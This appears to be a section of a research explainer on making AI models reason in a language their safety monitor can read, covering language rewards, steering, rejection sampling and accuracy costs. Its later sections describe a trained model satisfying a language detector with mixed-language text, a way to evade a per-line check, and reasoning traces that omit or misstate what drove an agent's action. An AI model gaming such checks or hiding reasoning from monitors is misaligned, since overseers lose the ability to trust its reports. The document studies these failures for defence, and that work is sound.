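In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned the most reward. The developer can add a small reward for using the right language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, used these rewards:

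| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with enough of the response in the required language | 1.1 |
| Correct, but with too little in that language | 1.0 |
| Wrong, in any language | 0.1 |
| Repetitive or badly formatted | 0 |

The model gains far more from answering correctly than from using the required language, so it has little incentive to use that language when doing so makes it less accurate.

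Without a language reward, training can make a model's choice of language less predictable. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched languages in 8.8% of its answers to Chinese maths problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, which had reinforcement learning for correct answers, switched in 77.4%. The two models' training differed in other ways, so the reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a more controlled case, in which researchers trained a model to reason sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese, and then rewarded only correct answers on one set of questions. The model moved towards Chinese on those questions and on a second set that earned no rewards.

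A developer should therefore measure compliance again after any further training. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can also change which language it writes in. When Shafique and Marchisio applied one common compression method to two models, the share of traces in the required language fell by 5.4 percentage points in one and rose by 4.3 in the other.

### Steering the model's internal state

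Steering changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, ran translated sentences through two small models and found the direction in which the internal states varied most. Because the sentences had the same meaning in each language, that direction should mostly reflect the language. They then adjusted each new state *h* along it:

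new *h* = *h* + *s* × *p* × *v*

Here *v* is the direction, *p* is how far *h* lies from the average along that direction, and *s* sets the strength. Setting *s* to −1 removes the language component. Setting it to −5, as they often did, reverses the component and makes it four times as large.

When English text switched to Chinese halfway through, steering reduced a measure of language mixing in Llama 3.2 1B's continuations from 0.64 to 0.03, close to the 0.02 for plain English. But small changes in *s* could make the model repeat itself endlessly, and the researchers didn't test whether a steered model could still do useful work. Both models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about a frontier model.

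### Rejecting text in the wrong language

The developer's system can also check the language of finished text and ask the model to try again if the language is wrong. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) did this to collect training data for *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, sampling from DeepSeek-R1 until 1,000 traces in each language had passed the check. With a monitored model, the check has to run before the model acts on its reasoning.

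Rejection works well only if the model usually complies. If a share *p* of attempts is in the right language and each attempt is independent, getting an acceptable one takes 1/*p* attempts on average. That is about two for R1-Qwen-32B, which complies 46% of the time, but more than 60 for R1-Qwen-7B, which complies 1.6% of the time.

Low compliance also lets more bad text through. Suppose the check accepts all text in the right language and mistakenly accepts 1% of the rest. At 46% compliance, about 1% of the accepted texts will be in the wrong language. At 1.6% compliance, the figure is

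(0.984 × 0.01) / (0.016 + 0.984 × 0.01) = 0.38

or 38%. A developer should therefore get compliance high by other means first, and use rejection for what remains.

### The cost in accuracy

Qi and colleagues found that the fixed opening made traces readable to the user but usually lowered accuracy. The table shows accuracy with an instruction alone and then with the fixed opening added, averaged over the 11 languages:

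| Model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Primary-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

The loss in accuracy is small on easy problems and large on hard ones. Training R1-Qwen-7B on as few as 100 examples in a language also improved compliance, but again lowered accuracy.

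Li and colleagues found that restricting a model's language can lower or raise its accuracy. When they allowed QwQ-32B-Preview to write only Chinese in answer to Chinese prompts, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell by 5.6 points. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, keeping the model from switching to English raised its accuracy, probably because it had seen many such questions in Chinese. Some of the loss on MATH500 may come from the method of restriction, since blocking a token the model was about to write can disrupt the rest of the sentence.

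QwQ-32B-Preview dates from 2024 and the R1 and Skywork models from 2025, and none is close to today's frontier. A current model would probably lose less performance, but it would likely still lose some. In OmnilingualGAIA2, even Claude Opus 4.7 did worse outside English.

Better training can remove much of the cost. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on competition-style maths problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B, where the aim was to reason in the language of the question:

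| Method | Lines in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, no restriction | 6.7% | 24.0% |
| Instruction | 10.8% | 25.1% |
| Fixed opening | 94.9% | 24.8% |
| Training rewarded for correct answers only | 7.3% | 40.0% |
| Training with a plain language reward | 98.2% | 31.8% |
| Training with a gradually stricter language reward | 97.6% | 38.3% |

The last three rows are for models that the researchers trained, so they are comparable only with each other. The plain language reward lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and the gradual one lowered it by 1.7. The gradual method first requires only 10% of the lines to be in the required language, then raises that share in steps to 95%. It moves to the next step only when at least 90% of the model's correct, well-formed responses meet the current level.

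The fixed opening doesn't seem to reduce accuracy in this table, but on a second set of maths questions it lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 37.4%. A developer can't assume that a method that preserves accuracy on one kind of task will do so on another.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) found that models could be trained to reason in Greek with almost no loss in performance. Before training, the models, from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. After training on about 118,000 Greek examples, half of them with reasoning traces, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. The best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5 on a Greek test, compared with 77.2 for the original model.

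This test couldn't have detected a moderate loss, though. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one version three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some starting values, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Chance variation could hide any loss smaller than that 7.7-point range, and most studies of language restrictions train each version only once. The Greek questions were also easier than competition maths, where losses were largest in the other experiments. Both researchers work for the company that released the trained models.

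### Why English usually costs less

These drawbacks mostly come from making a model reason in a language other than English. A developer whose monitor reads English best would usually want the model to reason in English, which has much smaller drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts, so an English-only rule would rarely have affected those answers.

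For questions in other languages, Barua and colleagues separated the difficulty of understanding the question from the difficulty of reasoning in its language. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 English reasoning traces and tested it on MATH500. It solved 94.6% of the problems when both the question and the reasoning were in English. With the question in another language, it solved these shares:

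| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

In most of these languages, the model understood the question well and lost accuracy only when it couldn't reason in English. The exception was Swahili, where it lost 23 points even when it reasoned in English.

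Larger models had the same weakness. When R1-Qwen-32B had to reason in the language of the question instead of English, its accuracy on competition maths fell by 28.8% on average. In all nine languages, it did no better than the 7B version did when reasoning in English.

English has this advantage because models are trained on far more reasoning in it. Training on reasoning in another language can narrow the gap. After training on 1,000 traces translated into Telugu, Qwen3-8B-Base answered 34.0% of general questions correctly while reasoning in Telugu, compared with 15.5% after training on the 20,000 English traces.

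Because of this advantage, R1-Qwen-7B did better on harder Swahili problems in Shafique and Marchisio's results, solving 4.5% of the easiest problems and 35.7% of those one level up. It had reasoned in Swahili on about 90% of the easiest problems and 2% of the harder ones. Breaking the language rule made the model better at maths, so training that rewards only correct answers will tend to encourage it.

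Lin and Jurgens found a similar pattern across many models. Traces mostly in English were more likely to end in a correct answer, as were those that switched languages without changing the meaning. Traces that switched very often were more likely to end in a wrong one. These are associations, and frequent switching may be a sign of a hard problem rather than a cause of wrong answers. Li and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language when it got stuck.

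Models don't always reason in English without a language restriction. In Lin and Jurgens's collection, prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese. A developer whose monitor reads only English would need to enforce an English-only rule even for a model that usually reasons in English.

### Questions the model mistranslates

A model that reasons in English about a Swahili question first has to translate the question, at least in effect, and may mistranslate it. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, using open models such as Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Reasoning in English was generally more accurate, especially on graduate-level science, but many of the mistakes it produced were translation errors that the model would have avoided by reasoning in the original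 language.

For QwQ-32B on primary-school maths, translation errors caused 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On the science questions, the shares were 44% and 33%. These figures are approximate because an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified the mistakes. Translation errors affect a smaller share of all answers. If a model got 10% of Swahili questions wrong and 77% of those mistakes came from translation, fewer than 8% of its answers would be affected.

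A monitor that reads only the trace can miss these errors. Suppose a customer writes in Swahili to ask an agent *not* to close an account, and the agent's English trace begins by saying that the customer wants to close it. Given that mistake, the rest of the trace is sensible, including the decision to close the account. Nothing in the trace reveals the mistake, so the monitor should also have the original request and, if it can't read Swahili, a translation from a separate system.

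Training a model to reason in the user's language avoids some of these errors but can make the model harder to control. When told to think in English, Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models did so less than half the time after their Greek training. Further reinforcement learning raised compliance by 9.1 points, less than the researchers had aimed for. A developer who may later want English traces for a monitor should test whether such a model follows that instruction before releasing it.

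### Models that satisfy the language detector

Rewarding a model for using a particular language requires a program to identify the language of each response, and training can produce text that passes the program's check but breaks the rule. Wang and colleagues found this when they reproduced M-Thinker, an earlier training method that rewards a model for responding in the right language and for keeping its reasoning aligned across languages, as judged by a stronger model. In one published example, the trained model answered a Thai maths question in a jumble of Thai, English and Chinese. The detector, which gave the whole response a single label, labelled it Thai with more than 99.9999% confidence.

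The detector made the same kind of mistake as the measure Ki and colleagues criticised, which gave a perfect score to a trace that mixed German and English. But this mistake was part of the training, so the model could earn the alignment reward by drawing on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning, and the language reward by including enough Thai.

The same detector caused little trouble when Wang and colleagues used it for a language reward without the alignment reward. A coarse detector therefore does not always produce this behaviour by itself, and the risk seems to depend on what else the training rewards. M-Thinker was also a rival to the researchers' own method, and they worked from their reproduction of it.

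How strict the test is can change which method looks best. Wang and colleagues counted the responses that were both correct and mostly in the right language, using a looser and a stricter definition of "mostly":

| Training method | At least 80% of lines | At least 95% of lines |
|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Gradually stricter language reward | 37.9% | 34.3% |
| Plain language reward | 31.6% | 27.2% |

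M-Thinker comes first by the looser definition and last by the stricter one.

The gradual method checks each line separately, so a model might get around it by putting a lot of English into one long line and keeping the other lines in Thai. The longest lines did get longer in several languages, so Wang and colleagues checked them with a different detector, DeepSeek-V3, which had not been used in that training. It found mixed languages in only 0.7% to 1.6% of them.

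A developer should likewise never rely only on the detector used in training. A second detector that works differently, such as by labeling individual words, can check samples of the model's output. The developer should keep its results out of the rewards, because a detector the model is trained against is no longer an independent check. People who read the language should also check some of the samples, since both detectors may miss the same things.

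### Whether a restriction closes the language gap

In principle, restricting the model's languages closes the gap completely if the monitor's detection rate is high enough in every permitted language. The developer then has to worry about how often the model breaks the rule and about text that the rule can't cover.

A model that complies with the language rule 98% of the time would still write 2,000 of 100,000 traces in other languages, as many as the unread outputs in the earlier example. These traces are easier to handle than those outputs, because there was no good reason to write them in another language and the system can ask for another attempt. But they may be concentrated in the hardest tasks, where compliance tends to drop sharply, so the developer should measure compliance on tasks as difficult as the model's real work.

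Final outputs are the main text that the rule can't cover. An agent that reasons in English and writes to customers in Swahili still needs a translation layer or a monitor that reads Swahili. The English trace can help, because the monitor can compare what the agent planned to write with a translation of what it wrote.

A readable trace may also fail to reflect the model's actual reasoning. The agent that left the note about supplier C out of its Hausa trace could have done the same in English. Wang and colleagues found signs that the language a model writes in can be partly a surface feature. They trained a model to reason in other languages, and the internal states in its middle layers were about as closely aligned with English as those of a model that reasoned mostly in English. The two models differed mainly in their last layers, which turn the result into words.

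Restricting reasoning to English could make some traces less informative. In Zhao and colleagues' maths test, R1-Qwen-32B's answers seemed to depend much less on its trace when the trace was in English than when it was in Swahili. An English trace would still be more useful to a monitor that reads only English, but a Swahili trace might be more useful to one that reads both languages well. A developer with such a monitor should compare its detection rates on the same tasks with and without the restriction before deciding whether to impose it.
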